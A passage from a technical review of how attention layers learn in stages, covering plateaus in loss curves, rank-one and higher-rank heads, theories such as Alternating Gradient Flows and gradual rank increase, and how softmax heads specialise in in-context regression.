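| 5 | 0.308 | plateau | brief or none | brief or none |
| 6 | 0.269 | plateau | plateau | brief or none |
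| 7 | 0.237 | plateau | brief or none | brief or none |
| 8 | 0.210 | end | end | end |

A clear plateau occurs when the number of learned directions $m$ is a multiple of $R$. (The published text has "$m$ that divides $R$", which reverses the relation, since the rank-two curves have a plateau at $m=6$ and 6 does not divide 2.) At these values of $m$, the active heads are all full, meaning that a layer with $h$ active heads has learned $hR$ directions, the most that $h$ heads can express.

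The rule also covers ranks that do not divide the number of dimensions evenly. By this rule, a model with rank 3 has long plateaus at 0, 3 and 6 learned directions, and its third head has only two directions left to learn. With rank 8, only the plateau at the start remains, because one head can learn all the directions. Zhang and colleagues ran experiments with every rank from 1 to 8. Which plateaus count as conspicuous is a judgement by eye, and a brief plateau can be hard to tell from a bend in the curve.

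The value weights are better evidence for the mechanism than the loss is. In further runs, Zhang and colleagues recorded these weights in a layer with five heads and the four eigenvalues from 0.4 to 0.1. With rank 2, one value weight grew as the loss left its starting level, and another grew as the loss left the level it reached after two directions had been learned. With rank 3, the second value weight grew only after three directions had been learned. With rank 4, a single value weight grew and the other four heads stayed inactive. The other drops in the loss happened without a new value weight growing, as expected if those drops come from heads that are already active.

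A full-rank head can thus produce the same kind of loss curve as merged attention, with a single long plateau at the start. The two differ internally, because merged heads all become active together and share one solution. The plateau's length depends on the initial weights as it does for a rank-one head, so it is much more sensitive to them than in merged attention.

### Heads, pairs and directions

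Zhang and colleagues describe each quick drop in the loss as the growth of one more key-query pair. The training equations also allow every pair in the head to contribute to every direction. While the weights are near zero, growth along $e_1$ depends only on $\lambda_1$ and the shared value weight, so all the pairs turn towards $e_1$ and keep the proportions they started with.

The layer's output cannot reveal how a head divides the work among its pairs. Take a rank-two head whose first key and query both equal $s_1e_1$ and whose second key and query both equal $s_2e_2$. Now replace the two pairs with

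$$k_1 = q_1 = \frac{s_1e_1 + s_2e_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad k_2 = q_2 = \frac{s_1e_1 - s_2e_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

When we add the products $k_rq_r^\top$, the mixed terms cancel and the sum is $s_1^2e_1e_1^\top + s_2^2e_2e_2^\top$, as before. Neither pair lies along an eigenvector any more, but the head makes the same predictions. The sum of its squared weights is also the same, so a preference for small weights would not favour either version.

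A two-layer linear network also spreads each direction over many hidden units. Dragutinović and colleagues make this comparison explicit, reporting that in simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the key and query matrices of an active head follow the dynamics of a deep linear network. The match is empirical and isn't backed by a theorem.

Within a single training run, heads become active one after another because they start at different sizes and the largest outgrows the others. Each active head also learns its directions one at a time, because their eigenvalues differ. The main effect of the number of key-query pairs is to limit how many directions a head can learn.

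In their later paper on simplicity bias, Zhang and colleagues measure a solution's complexity by the number of heads needed to express it. A rank-four head that has learned four directions is then as simple as one that has learned a single direction, although it would be four times as complex if they counted principal components instead. The two measures agree only for rank-one heads.

### When eigenvalues are equal

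The two kinds of sequence differ when some eigenvalues are equal. Zhang and colleagues tested eigenvalues of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, for which the loss levels for zero to four learned directions would be 1, 0.69, 0.38, 0.26 and 0.14. Plateaus between equally strong directions, such as the one at 0.69, appeared with some random seeds but not others.

The length of such a plateau depends entirely on the random initial weights. Suppose two rank-one heads are aligned with perpendicular directions of eigenvalue 0.35, and that one starts at 0.02 and the other at 0.01. By the waiting formula, they become active after about $408\tau$ and $816\tau$, so the plateau between them is as long as the one before. If the smaller head starts at 0.019 instead, it becomes active $21\tau$ after the first, and the two drops in loss almost merge.

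The angle between the heads also affects the length of the plateau, because only the part of the smaller head perpendicular to the larger one remains useful. Two heads that start nearly parallel will have a longer plateau between them than expected from their sizes alone.

The same equations predict that this plateau disappears in a head of rank two. Both directions grow by the same factor and use the same value weight, so a difference in their starting sizes has only a logarithmic effect. The layer should learn the two directions of eigenvalue 0.35 in one drop in the loss, then pause before the next head learns the two weaker ones.

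When two eigenvalues are equal, any direction in the plane of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector, so the two that a numerical routine returns are arbitrary. A head halfway between those two is still perfectly aligned with a principal component. The correct test for a match is whether the head's key and query lie in the plane.

### Larger inputs

Zhang and colleagues also trained layers on inputs with 32 and 64 dimensions, using 127 examples per prompt and eigenvalues proportional to $1/d$. Both layers had eight heads, with rank 4 for 32 dimensions and rank 8 for 64. The loss curves were noisier, but the researchers judged their shape similar to that of the low-dimensional runs.

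The 32-dimensional run supports the rule about multiples of $R$ less strongly than the eight-dimensional experiment does, because most of the predicted steps are small. The loss formula predicts that the loss, which starts at 1, falls by 0.48 when the first head learns its four directions, by 0.13 when the second head learns its four, and by only 0.016 when the last head does. Noise can easily hide a step that small, even if the last head becomes active as abruptly as the first.

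### Counting drops and interpreting heads

The eight-dimensional experiment shows eight long plateaus at rank 1, four at rank 2 and two at rank 4, although all three layers learn the same eight directions. The number of plateaus is closer to the number of heads in use, but these numbers can differ if two heads become active almost together, or if a weak direction inside an active head grows slowly enough to produce its own plateau.

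High rank also complicates ablation, the common practice of switching off a component to find out what it does. In the trained rank-one layer, switching off the head on $e_1$ should raise the loss from 0.21 to 0.54, and the increase measures that one direction's contribution. In the rank-four layer, switching off the first head removes the four strongest directions together and should raise the loss to 0.85. This increase shows that the head is important, but not that it contains four separable parts.

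Finding those parts requires the matrix $v_i\sum_r k_{i,r}q_{i,r}^\top$, which describes the head's full contribution to the prediction. In this task, its eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues are the learned directions, and the eigenvalues are their strengths. Comparing individual key vectors with the eigenvectors of $\Lambda$ worked for the rank-one layer, but it could make a rank-four head appear to have learned no clean direction when it has learned four.

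## General theories of inactive and active units

Most of the explanation of how an inactive head grows is not specific to attention. Inactive heads affect one another only through the remaining error, and that error hardly changes until one of them becomes large. Hidden neurons in other small networks behave similarly, so several research groups have tried to explain stepwise learning for a whole class of networks. In this section, a unit means a hidden neuron or an attention head.

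### Alternating Gradient Flows

The most explicit of these theories is an algorithm that imitates training. Daniel Kunin and colleagues introduced it in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, and AGF is its usual abbreviation. It applies to networks that add up the outputs of their units, provided that a unit with zero weights outputs zero. Every unit is inactive at the start. AGF then repeats two steps:

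1. The active units stay fixed. Each inactive unit follows the gradient separately, as if the other inactive units did not exist, until the weights of one of them reach a total length of 1.
2. That unit joins the active ones. All the active units then minimise the loss together, with the inactive units left out, until they settle.

The error that remains after the second step determines how the inactive units move in the next round. They start that round with the sizes and directions they had at the end of the previous one, so growth on one plateau carries over to the next. The algorithm stops when no inactive units are left or the loss has reached a local minimum.

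In AGF only the first step takes time. In a real network the active units also take time to settle, but with smaller initial weights the wait before each activation becomes much longer than this settling time, so the loss curve approaches a staircase with vertical drops.

The theory measures the promise of an inactive unit by its utility, the average product of the unit's output and the remaining error:

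$$U_i(\theta_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[r\, f_i(\theta_i)\right], \qquad r = y - \sum_{j\ \text{active}} f_j .$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the vector of all the weights in unit $i$, and $f_i$ is the unit's output. If the utility $U_i$ is positive, adding a little of this output to the prediction lowers the loss. Gradient flow moves an inactive unit in the direction that raises its utility fastest, $\tau\,d\theta_i/dt = \nabla U_i$, apart from tiny terms that contain the outputs of other inactive units.

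### Turning and growing near zero

Suppose that multiplying all of a unit's weights by $c$ multiplies its utility by $c^\kappa$. For a hidden neuron in a two-layer linear network, $\kappa = 2$, because the output is a product of two weights. For a rank-one attention head, $\kappa = 3$. Now split the weight vector into its length $\rho$ and its direction $\bar\theta$, a vector of length 1. The equation of motion becomes

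$$\tau\frac{d\bar\theta}{dt} = \rho^{\kappa-2}\, P\,\nabla U(\bar\theta), \qquad \tau\frac{d\rho}{dt} = \kappa\,\rho^{\kappa-1}\, U(\bar\theta),$$

where $P$ removes the part of the gradient that points along $\bar\theta$ and would only change the length.

The equation for the length has one more factor of $\rho$ than the equation for the direction. For a head with $\rho = 0.01$, the direction changes at a rate proportional to 0.01 and the length at a rate proportional to 0.0001, so the head can turn a long way while its output remains negligible. Relative to its current length, though, it grows about as fast as it turns. It has to grow a hundredfold to become active, and it turns during that growth rather than before it.

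How long this takes depends on the utility that the unit's direction has had along the way. Kunin and colleagues add this up in the accumulated utility,

$$S(t) = \int_0^t \kappa\, U(\bar\theta(s))\, ds .$$

The equation for the length then has a simple solution. With initial length $\rho_0$,

$$\ln\rho = \ln\rho_0 + \frac{S}{\tau} \quad (\kappa = 2), \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{\rho} = \frac{1}{\rho_0} - \frac{S}{\tau} \quad (\kappa = 3).$$

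The jump time is when $\rho$ reaches 1. This happens once the accumulated utility reaches $\tau\ln(1/\rho_0)$ for $\kappa = 2$, or $\tau(1/\rho_0 - 1)$ for $\kappa = 3$. The unit with the earliest jump time activates next. A unit jumps earlier if it starts larger or in a better direction. A head that has to shrink before it can grow has negative utility while it shrinks.

### The jump time of an attention head

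For a rank-one head the utility is $v\,k^\top G\,q$, where $G$ again measures how the remaining error correlates with the products of $\beta$ and $x_q$. Let $\lambda$ be the largest eigenvalue of $\Lambda$ that the layer has not yet learned. The largest eigenvalue of $G$ is then $\lambda^2$. The best direction maximises the utility over all weights with $v^2 + \|k\|^2 + \|q\|^2 = 1$.

For given lengths, $k^\top G\,q$ is at most $\lambda^2\|k\|\|q\|$, and it reaches this value when the key and query both lie along the unlearned eigenvector. What remains is to maximise the product of three lengths whose squares add up to 1. The product is largest when all three are equal, at $1/\sqrt3$ each. The maximal utility is therefore

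$$U^* = \lambda^2\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\right)^3 = \frac{\lambda^2}{3\sqrt3}.$$

In the four-head run, this is 0.031 for the strongest direction and 0.0019 for the weakest. (The published value is $N$ times larger because Kunin and colleagues sum over the examples in the prompt instead of averaging.)

A head that points in the best direction throughout accumulates utility at the rate $3U^* = \lambda^2/\sqrt3$. For a small head the threshold is close to $\tau/\rho_0$, which gives a jump time of

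$$t_{\text{jump}} \approx \frac{\sqrt3\,\tau}{\lambda^2\rho_0} = \frac{\tau}{\lambda^2 v_0}.$$

The last step uses $\rho_0 = \sqrt3\,v_0$, since the value, key and query all start at size $v_0$. The resulting waiting time is the same as the one from the direct analysis of a single head.

The utility of a linear hidden neuron has the form $s\,ab$, where $s$ is the strength of the mode. The maximum utility on the unit circle is $s/2$, and the neuron's jump time is $(\tau/s)\ln(1/\rho_0)$, where $\rho_0$ is the initial size. The jump time grows only logarithmically in $1/\rho_0$, as in merged attention, whereas a rank-one head's jump time is proportional to $1/\rho_0$.

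A second difference limits what the formula can predict. When $\kappa = 2$, each doubling of the length takes the same time, and a neuron that starts at 0.01 needs almost seven doublings, so any early misalignment lasts for only a small part of the wait. When $\kappa = 3$, the first doubling takes half of the wait and the second takes a quarter, so a badly aligned head has low utility for a large part of the plateau. Kunin and colleagues proved that, as the initial weights shrink, the alignment time becomes negligible compared with the wait only if $\kappa = 2$. For an attention head, the formula therefore gives a lower bound on the jump time.

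A head in the four-head run has zero initial utility if its value weight, key and query all start at size 0.02, with the key along $e_1$ and the query along $e_2$. In the early training equations, this head becomes active after about $470\tau$, compared with $312\tau$ for a head that starts out aligned. Smaller initial weights lengthen both waits by the same factor, so the misaligned head always takes about one and a half times as long.

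### The attention experiment

Kunin and colleagues applied AGF to the regression task with rank-one heads, using the same set-up as Zhang and colleagues. An attention layer is not strictly one of the two-layer networks for which they derived AGF, so they treated each head as a neuron with cubic utility.

Their argument is by induction. If the active heads have correctly learned the first $m$ eigenvectors, the utility of every inactive head has its maximum along the next eigenvector and no other local maxima. In the second step of the algorithm, the new head keeps its direction and only adjusts its strength. The older heads don't move, because the eigenvectors are perpendicular and the loss splits into one term per head. This part of the argument assumes that the new head is perfectly aligned when it becomes active, but real heads are only nearly aligned.

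In the experiment, the researchers compared gradient flow with the predicted strengths, the lower bounds on the jump times and a numerical run of AGF, and judged the approximation excellent. The numerical run is the stronger test of timing because each lower bound requires the size of the largest inactive head at the previous jump, which AGF computes by following every inactive head from the beginning.

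### Where AGF provably matches training

Researchers have so far proved that AGF and gradient flow agree for only one kind of network, the diagonal linear network, which is linear regression with each coefficient written as a product $u_iv_i$ of two trained weights. In 2023, Scott Pesme and Nicolas Flammarion worked out the complete sequence of saddles and jump times that gradient flow follows in this model as the initial weights shrink to zero. Kunin and colleagues proved that AGF produces the same sequence. The proof is possible because each unit has only two weights, so its direction is a single angle and its accumulated utility has an exact formula.

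Even in this simple model, an active unit can become inactive again when inputs are correlated, because activating one coefficient can change the best value of another. In a demonstration with two coefficients, the first became active, returned to zero and later became active with the opposite sign. This does not happen in the regression layer because its learned directions are perpendicular.

There is still no general proof. For fully connected linear networks, the sequence that AGF produces is a conjecture, which Kunin and colleagues confirmed only when the input covariance satisfies a special condition. They also trained a network of 18 neurons with squared activations to add numbers modulo 20, where sums wrap around as on a clock face. The inputs contained three frequencies, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them in that order. The derivation for this task assumes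 that a group of neurons becomes active together, although AGF itself activates neurons one at a time. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) has since extended the framework to longer algebraic sequences. It describes how inactive neurons turn toward the direction most correlated with the error, while active neurons determine that error.

### A complete proof for products of three or more factors

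Until recently, complete proofs from the first saddle to the last mostly concerned linear networks, which multiply two factors together. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev, 2026) proved the full sequence for a model that multiplies three or more factors. The model has to reproduce a tensor, a table of numbers with at least three indices, as a sum of terms, each a product of one vector per index. The target is also a sum of such products, and for each index, the vectors from different terms are perpendicular.

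For each pairing of a model term with a target component, the theory defines an activation clock, the time at which the term would become large in that component if nothing else were present. The theory predicts what training does by taking the pairs in order of their clocks, earliest first. If the term and the component are both still free, the term learns the component. Otherwise, the pair is skipped. Yarotsky and colleagues proved that for almost all random initial weights, gradient flow approaches this sequence of learning steps as the initial weights shrink. With three factors, the waits are inversely proportional to the initial size of the weights, as they are for a rank-one head.

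The order in which the model learns the components remains partly random in this limit. The model can learn a weak component first if some term happens to start out well placed for it. If there are fewer terms than components, the model may not end up with the strongest ones.

Like the tensor model, an attention head multiplies three factors, but its single value weight drives growth along every eigenvector. Each head therefore learns the strongest unlearned direction, and the eigenvalues should determine the order of learning as the initial weights are made smaller. In the tensor model, each component has its own factors, so a weak component can keep an early lead. The theorem does not cover the attention layer because the layer's directions share a value weight and so are not perpendicular in all three factors.

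### Gradual rank increase

An earlier theory follows the rank of the weight matrices instead of the number of active units. A standard attention head has four weight matrices, for keys, queries, values and outputs. They affect the head's output only through two products, $W_KW_Q^\top$ and $W_VW_O^\top$. Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, proved that, under certain assumptions, these products gain rank one step at a time.

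The main assumption is that all four matrices are diagonal. Each diagonal entry of a product is then simply $u_iv_i$, for instance one key weight times one query weight. Gradient flow gives

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = v_i\,g_i, \qquad \frac{dv_i}{dt} = u_i\,g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the rate at which the loss falls as the product $u_iv_i$ increases. Near a saddle, $g_i$ is almost constant, so each entry grows like a mode of a two-layer linear network. From an initial size $\alpha$, it becomes large after a time of about $\ln(1/\alpha)/|g_i|$, and the entry with the largest $|g_i|$ gets there first. To predict the later stages, the theory keeps a record of how far each of the other entries has grown, much as AGF does with accumulated utility.

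The theorem covers transformers with softmax and any number of layers, as long as training changes only the attention weights. In every stage, only one of the two products in a single head of a single layer can gain rank, and it gains at most one. The theorem assumes that no two entries become large at the same rescaled time, that each resting point is a strict minimum for the entries already active, and that a small disturbance at the start of a drop does not change where the drop ends. Boix-Adserà and colleagues checked these conditions in simulations of a single diagonal head that learned to imitate another. The stages were already visible at $\alpha = 0.01$.

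For linear attention, the theorem doesn't determine when the plateau ends. Without softmax, a head's output is the key-query part multiplied by the value part. When both are zero, increasing either one alone doesn't change the loss, so every $g_i$ is zero. The predicted wait is therefore infinite, which means that the plateau lasts longer than any fixed multiple of $\ln(1/\alpha)$. This is consistent with a wait proportional to $1/v_0$.

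Softmax changes the start of training because it gives every position a nearly equal, positive weight even when all the scores are close to zero. The head therefore outputs an average of the values, and the value weights can immediately begin to grow exponentially. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses an attention model with initial weights of size $\varepsilon$ and finds that the key and query matrices stay at order $\varepsilon$ throughout the first stage, while other weights in the model line up along a single direction. This stage lasts for a time of order $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$.

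### Rank in practical transformers

Boix-Adserà and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers without these assumptions. They used vision transformers on the image collections CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and a GPT-2 model on text from Wikipedia. They trained all layers using Adam and cross-entropy loss. Ordinary initial weights are neither small nor low-rank, so they measured how far the two matrix products had moved from their starting values.

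They measured the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest one squared. A matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 1 has rank 3 but a stable rank of only 1.2, because one direction dominates. The stable rank of the change in weights rose gradually during training and stayed low compared with that of the initial weights. The increase was small on CIFAR-10 and easier to see on ImageNet. In a six-layer vision transformer with eight heads per layer, smaller initial weights made the effect stronger.

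These measurements support the idea that training adds a few directions first and more later, but they are much weaker evidence that this happens in separate stages. The researchers averaged the stable rank over all heads in a layer, and a smooth rise in that average could come either from many heads that each gain rank in steps or from heads that change continuously. The theorem also doesn't apply to cross-entropy without modification, because the weights may keep growing instead of settling at a resting point.

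### Paths between saddles

In their later paper on simplicity bias, Zhang and colleagues ask why training that leaves one saddle should arrive near another. Part of their answer is that gradient flow never leaves certain sets of weight settings, called invariant manifolds, once it is in them. For example, two heads with identical weights have identical gradients, so they stay identical. In linear attention, a head whose weights are all zero has zero gradient, so it stays at zero.

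Suppose a linear attention layer is at a stationary point with two active heads and all others exactly zero. If we perturb one of the inactive heads, the layer trains as if it had only three heads, and it can converge only to a stationary point of a three-head layer. This is one saddle-to-saddle transition. A softmax head at zero generally does not stay there, because it still averages the values and its value weights have a nonzero gradient. For softmax attention, only the version with identical heads applies.

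In real training, every inactive head is slightly away from zero, so the layer is only near such a set. It stays near only if one head grows much faster than the rest. To study this growth, Zhang and colleagues analyse simplified equations that hold close to zero. In a linear network with initial weights of size $\epsilon$, by the time the strongest direction reaches order 1, the next has grown to about $\epsilon^{1-s_2/s_1}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their strengths. If the second is half as strong as the first and the initial weights are 0.0001, the second reaches about 0.01. In linear attention, the race between heads keeps all but the leading head small, whatever the strengths. The step from these early equations to the full path between saddles is a heuristic argument, as they state.

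The theory also predicts that some networks should not learn in stages. A two-layer network with tanh units behaves like a linear network near zero, and its weights align along one direction. But tanh becomes noticeably nonlinear as its input grows, so even with aligned weights the network can compute functions that a single neuron cannot. The alignment therefore does not lead the network to the next saddle, and in a simulation its later training did not follow the usual pattern. When Zhang and colleagues replaced tanh with $z\tanh(z)$, which is quadratic near zero, the stages returned.

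The loss can also fall in steps without an initial plateau. The researchers started a linear network with large weights of low rank, plus a small random disturbance. This starting point is far from any saddle but close to an invariant manifold. The loss first fell exponentially, then levelled off and dropped again in steps. They had not seen this pattern reported before.

### How much each theory proves

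| Theory | Networks | What the proof covers | What remains approximate or open |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alternating Gradient Flows* | Two-layer networks and rank-one linear attention | Same sequence as gradient flow in diagonal linear networks, in the limit of zero initial weights | Agreement with gradient flow in attention and in two-layer networks generally |
| Boix-Adserà and colleagues | Smooth networks of any depth with diagonal weights | At most one new entry per stage, for all stages, if the assumptions about training hold | Whether those assumptions hold, and all networks with full weight matrices |
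| Zhang and colleagues | Layers of neurons, convolutional kernels or heads | Resting points and invariant manifolds in general, and separation in simplified early equations | The full path from saddle to saddle |
| Yarotsky and colleagues | Sums of products of three or more vectors, with perpendicular targets | Complete order and timing for almost all random initial weights, in the limit of zero size | Attention, where all directions share a value weight |

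Most of this work is difficult to extend to deep networks. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, studied how deep ReLU networks leave the saddle at zero. Along the best escape direction, the largest singular value in layer $\ell$ is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times any other. This guarantees only a factor of two in layer 16, and the result covers only the first escape. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that in deeper networks the type of layer still determines whether directions or units separate, and their simulations are consistent with this.

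### Observations that would count against them

An experiment can show that a network does not meet a theorem's conditions or that an approximation fails, but it cannot refute the theorem. AGF is the easiest to test because it makes a prediction for each unit. One can run AGF and a real network from the same initial weights and compare which head becomes active and when. If the two disagree, and the disagreement does not shrink with smaller initial weights, the approximation is wrong for that network.

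AGF also assumes that inactive heads do not influence one another. We could test this by setting every inactive head to zero halfway through a plateau, except the one that AGF predicts will activate next. The next drop in the loss should then come at the same time as it would have without the change. A much later drop would mean that the zeroed heads had been contributing and that the assumption was wrong.

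The loss curve alone is a poor test. Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that loss curves are often smooth in practice and suggest that a smooth curve may consist of many small transitions. This may be true, but any smooth curve would fit this explanation, so the evidence has to come from individual units. Barez and colleagues point to controlled experiments in which many heads gradually came to copy patterns from earlier in the prompt, and their combined effect produced a sharp transition. Those networks lie outside AGF's assumptions, but the result shows that the loss can drop suddenly without a sudden change in any one head.

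The clearest contradiction of gradual rank increase would be a diagonal network in which two entries regularly became large in the same stage, even when the initial weights were very small and unequal. It would also count against the broader idea if the change in a practical transformer's weights had high rank from the first steps of training.

The account by Zhang and colleagues would be weakened if training plateaued at a function that no narrower version of the network could compute at a fixed point. This would not contradict their theorems, since they have not shown that their list of fixed points is complete, but it would mean that a plateau does not always correspond to a simpler network. For linear attention, another test separates their account from the behaviour of the tensor model. If the eigenvalues are distinct and the initial weights are random, shrinking those weights should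 make the strongest-first order more reliable. If the order stayed just as random, the shared value weight would not be selecting directions as the equations predict.

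## What heads specialise in under softmax attention

In linear attention with rank-one heads, each head ends up aligned with one principal component. Softmax attention can produce a similar stepwise loss curve, but its heads often specialise differently. Depending on the task, researchers have found heads that each handle one output, heads that pair up with opposite signs, and heads that all learn the same thing before they diverge.

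### Softmax on the same regression task

Zhang and colleagues repeated their main experiments with softmax added and everything else unchanged. The loss dropped abruptly once in all six runs with merged key-query weights, but it dropped several times with separate rank-one keys and queries, with much slower training between drops. The two versions therefore still differ under softmax, though the evidence comes only from simulations. The loss curves also can't show whether each softmax head learned one principal component.

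A short calculation makes the resemblance plausible. When the scores $s_1, \dots, s_N$ of the examples are small, softmax gives each example a weight of about $\frac{1}{N}(1 + s_n - \bar{s})$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average score. A head with value weight $v$ then outputs approximately

$$v\,\bar{y} + \frac{v}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} y_n\,(s_n - \bar{s}).$$

The sum on the right is linear attention with the average score subtracted. The term $v\bar{y}$, a multiple of the average output in the prompt, does not appear in linear attention.

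In this task the query input has mean zero, so the average $\bar{y}$ is uncorrelated with the right answer and does not make the value weights grow immediately, although it can in other tasks. The gradient still vanishes when all weights are zero, and training from small weights can still begin on a plateau.

Softmax and linear attention also agree in very long prompts, even when the scores are not small. If we weight normally distributed inputs $x$ by $e^{x\cdot u}$, their mean moves from zero to $\Lambda u$. For a rank-one head, $u = (q\cdot x_q)\,k$, so the output approaches $v\,(w\cdot\Lambda k)(q\cdot x_q)$. Linear attention gives the same output when $\beta = \Lambda w$. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) reports matching experiments with single-layer models. As prompts got longer, the output, gradients and training weights of softmax attention approached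 those of normalised linear attention. Linear attention had the lower error throughout, but the gap shrank. A prompt of 31 examples is not long enough to guarantee this agreement.

### One head per task

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, studied regression with several outputs, which they call tasks. Each task depends on its own block of input coordinates, after a rotation that is the same in every prompt. The coefficients change from prompt to prompt, as in ordinary in-context regression, but the division into blocks is fixed, so the network can store it in its weights. The inputs vary equally in all directions, so no principal component stands out.

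Chen and colleagues proved that, with at least as many heads as tasks and suitable starting weights, one head ends up producing almost the entire prediction for each task. Their proof replaces the weight matrices with a few numbers. They choose starting weights that are all diagonal in coordinates aligned with the tasks, with equal entries within each block. Gradient flow preserves this structure. Each head then needs only two numbers per task:

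- $\omega_i$ measures how much attention an example gains from resembling the query in block $i$.
- $\mu_i$ measures how strongly the head adds the outputs it attends to into the prediction for task $i$.

With three heads and three tasks, there are 18 numbers to track. Chen and colleagues also assume that every head starts with its key weights equal to its query weights, and that $\omega_i$ starts at the same small value $\omega_0$ in all heads and tasks. The starting values of $\mu_i$ are small and positive, and for each task one head's value is larger than the others' by at least a fixed fraction.

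Training then passes through a warm-up, an emergence and a convergence phase. During the warm-up, the relative growth rate of $\omega_i$ is proportional to $\mu_i$. The relative growth rate of $\mu_i$ increases with $\omega_i$, minus an interference term that is nearly the same for all heads. A head with a larger $\mu_i$ therefore gains a larger $\omega_i$, which in turn extends its lead in $\mu_i$. The loss decreases only slowly in the meantime. Because $\mu_i$ adjusts much faster than $\omega_i$, the equations for the leading head reduce to

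$$\frac{d\omega_i}{dt} \approx \frac{s_i N}{\phi_i\sqrt{E}}\;\omega_i^2, \qquad T_i \approx \frac{\phi_i\sqrt{E}}{s_i N\,\omega_0},$$

where $s_i$ is the variance of the coefficients in task $i$ and $E$ is the length of the key vectors. The factor $\phi_i$ is 1 without noise and larger with it. This is the same quadratic growth as in a rank-one linear head, and again the wait is inversely proportional to the starting size, here $\omega_0$.

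The emergence phase is a brief period around time $T_i$ in which the leading head specialises in its task and the loss drops. In the convergence phase, the leading head's $\omega_i$ settles at $1/\sqrt{D_i}$, where $D_i$ is the number of inputs in the block. In the other heads, $\omega_i$ stays near its starting size and $\mu_i$ becomes negligible.

The final $\omega_i$ balances signal against noise. A larger value gives more weight to examples that resemble the query, which strengthens the signal, but it also concentrates attention on fewer examples, which makes the average noisier. At $\omega_i = 1/\sqrt{D_i}$, the noise is about that of a plain average over $N/e$ examples, or about 37 when $N = 100$.

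Chen and colleagues illustrated the phases with three heads, three equally strong tasks without noise, 30-dimensional inputs and 100 examples. They set the starting weights so that each head was ahead on a different task, and each finished as the main head for that task. The formula gives all three tasks the same emergence time, so this run does not test the order of learning. According to their approximate loss formula, three specialised heads leave about 21% of the initial error, compared with about 45% for the best single head.

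If the tasks differed in strength, the layer would learn them at different times. Without noise, a task with half the coefficient variance of another would take twice as long to learn. The loss could then fall in steps, one for each output the layer learns. The starting weights determine which head learns each task.

The theorem assumes that the heads start out aligned with the blocks, so it does not explain how randomly initialised heads would come to align with them. It also assumes that keys and queries start equal. The equations then keep them equal, so $\omega_i$ can never become negative, which rules out a solution that softmax heads do reach from random weights.

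### Positive and negative heads

He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained softmax layers on a single output, starting from ordinary random weights. Each prompt had 40 examples, with five-dimensional inputs that varied equally in all directions and outputs with noise of variance 0.1. The task was otherwise the familiar regression task, but each head had full-size key and query matrices, so one head could handle all five directions.

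In every trained head, the product of the key and query matrices was close to $\omega$ times the identity matrix. The sign of $\omega$ varied between heads, and each head's value weight $\mu$ had the same sign as its $\omega$. Heads with positive $\omega$ attend more to examples that resemble the query and add those examples' outputs to the prediction, while heads with negative $\omega$ attend more to examples that point away from the query and subtract their outputs.

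A layer with two heads learned one positive head and one negative head, with $\omega \approx \pm 0.13$ and $\mu \approx \pm 3.5$. A layer with four heads learned one positive head, two negative heads that together balanced it, and a dummy head that stayed close to zero. Dummy heads appeared only in some cases.

The opposite signs remove the unwanted average $\bar{y}$. When we add the small-score approximations for a head $(\mu, \omega)$ and its opposite $(-\mu, -\omega)$, the two copies of $\bar{y}$ cancel and the useful parts add up:

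$$\hat{y}_q \approx \frac{2\mu\omega}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} y_n\,(x_n - \bar{x})\cdot x_q .$$

This is one step of gradient descent on the examples, with step size $2\mu\omega$, after subtracting the average input $\bar{x}$ from each input. He et al. call it the debiased gradient-descent predictor.

In a prompt with one-dimensional inputs 1.5 and −0.5 and the rule $w = 1$, the outputs are also 1.5 and −0.5, and the right answer for a query input of 1 is 1. A positive head with $\omega = 0.13$ and $\mu = 3.5$ contributes 2.20, and the matching negative head contributes −1.30. Their sum is 0.90, close to the 0.91 that the formula gives. Most of each contribution comes from the average output of 0.5, which adds 1.75 to the positive head's contribution and −1.75 to the negative head's.

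In the trained two-head layer, the step size was 0.887. The best value according to the theory is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (1+\sigma^2)\,D/N},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, and this equals 0.879 for the experiment.

A single head can't cancel the average, so its attention has to be more selective for the useful part to stand out. The trained single head had $\omega \approx 0.52$, four times the value in the pair. More selective attention also brings more noise. Under the approximate loss derived by He and colleagues, the error beyond the unavoidable noise is about 0.27 for the best single head and 0.12 for an opposite pair. Layers with more than two heads performed the same as layers with two and learned nearly the same predictor.

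The heads can form opposite pairs without the exponential in softmax. When He et al. replaced it in turn with $1 + Cx$, $(1+Cx)^2$ and $1 + \tanh(x)$, the pairs formed again, with step sizes between 0.88 and 1.01. Like softmax, all three versions divide by the sum so that the weights add up to one, and this division makes a head output roughly $\mu\bar{y}$ when its scores are small.

### When the opposite signs appear

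He and colleagues observed the diagonal matrices and the matching signs early in training, and both persisted to the end. Their theory begins after the matrices have become diagonal, when each head has only the two numbers $\omega_h$ and $\mu_h$. To lowest order in small $\omega$, gradient flow gives, up to a common factor,

$$\frac{d\mu_h}{dt} = (1 - c\,\mu\cdot\omega)\,\omega_h - \frac{1+\sigma^2}{N}\sum_{j}\mu_j, \qquad \frac{d\omega_h}{dt} = (1 - c\,\mu\cdot\omega)\,\mu_h ,$$

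where $\mu\cdot\omega$ is the sum of $\mu_j\omega_j$ over the heads and $c = 1 + (1+\sigma^2)D/N$. The term with the sum of all $\mu_j$ is the same for every head, and it pushes that sum towards zero. The other terms make the sum $\mu_h + \omega_h$ grow and the difference $\mu_h - \omega_h$ shrink, so the two numbers acquire the same sign. This phase ends when $\mu\cdot\omega$ reaches $1/c$, which is the best step size.

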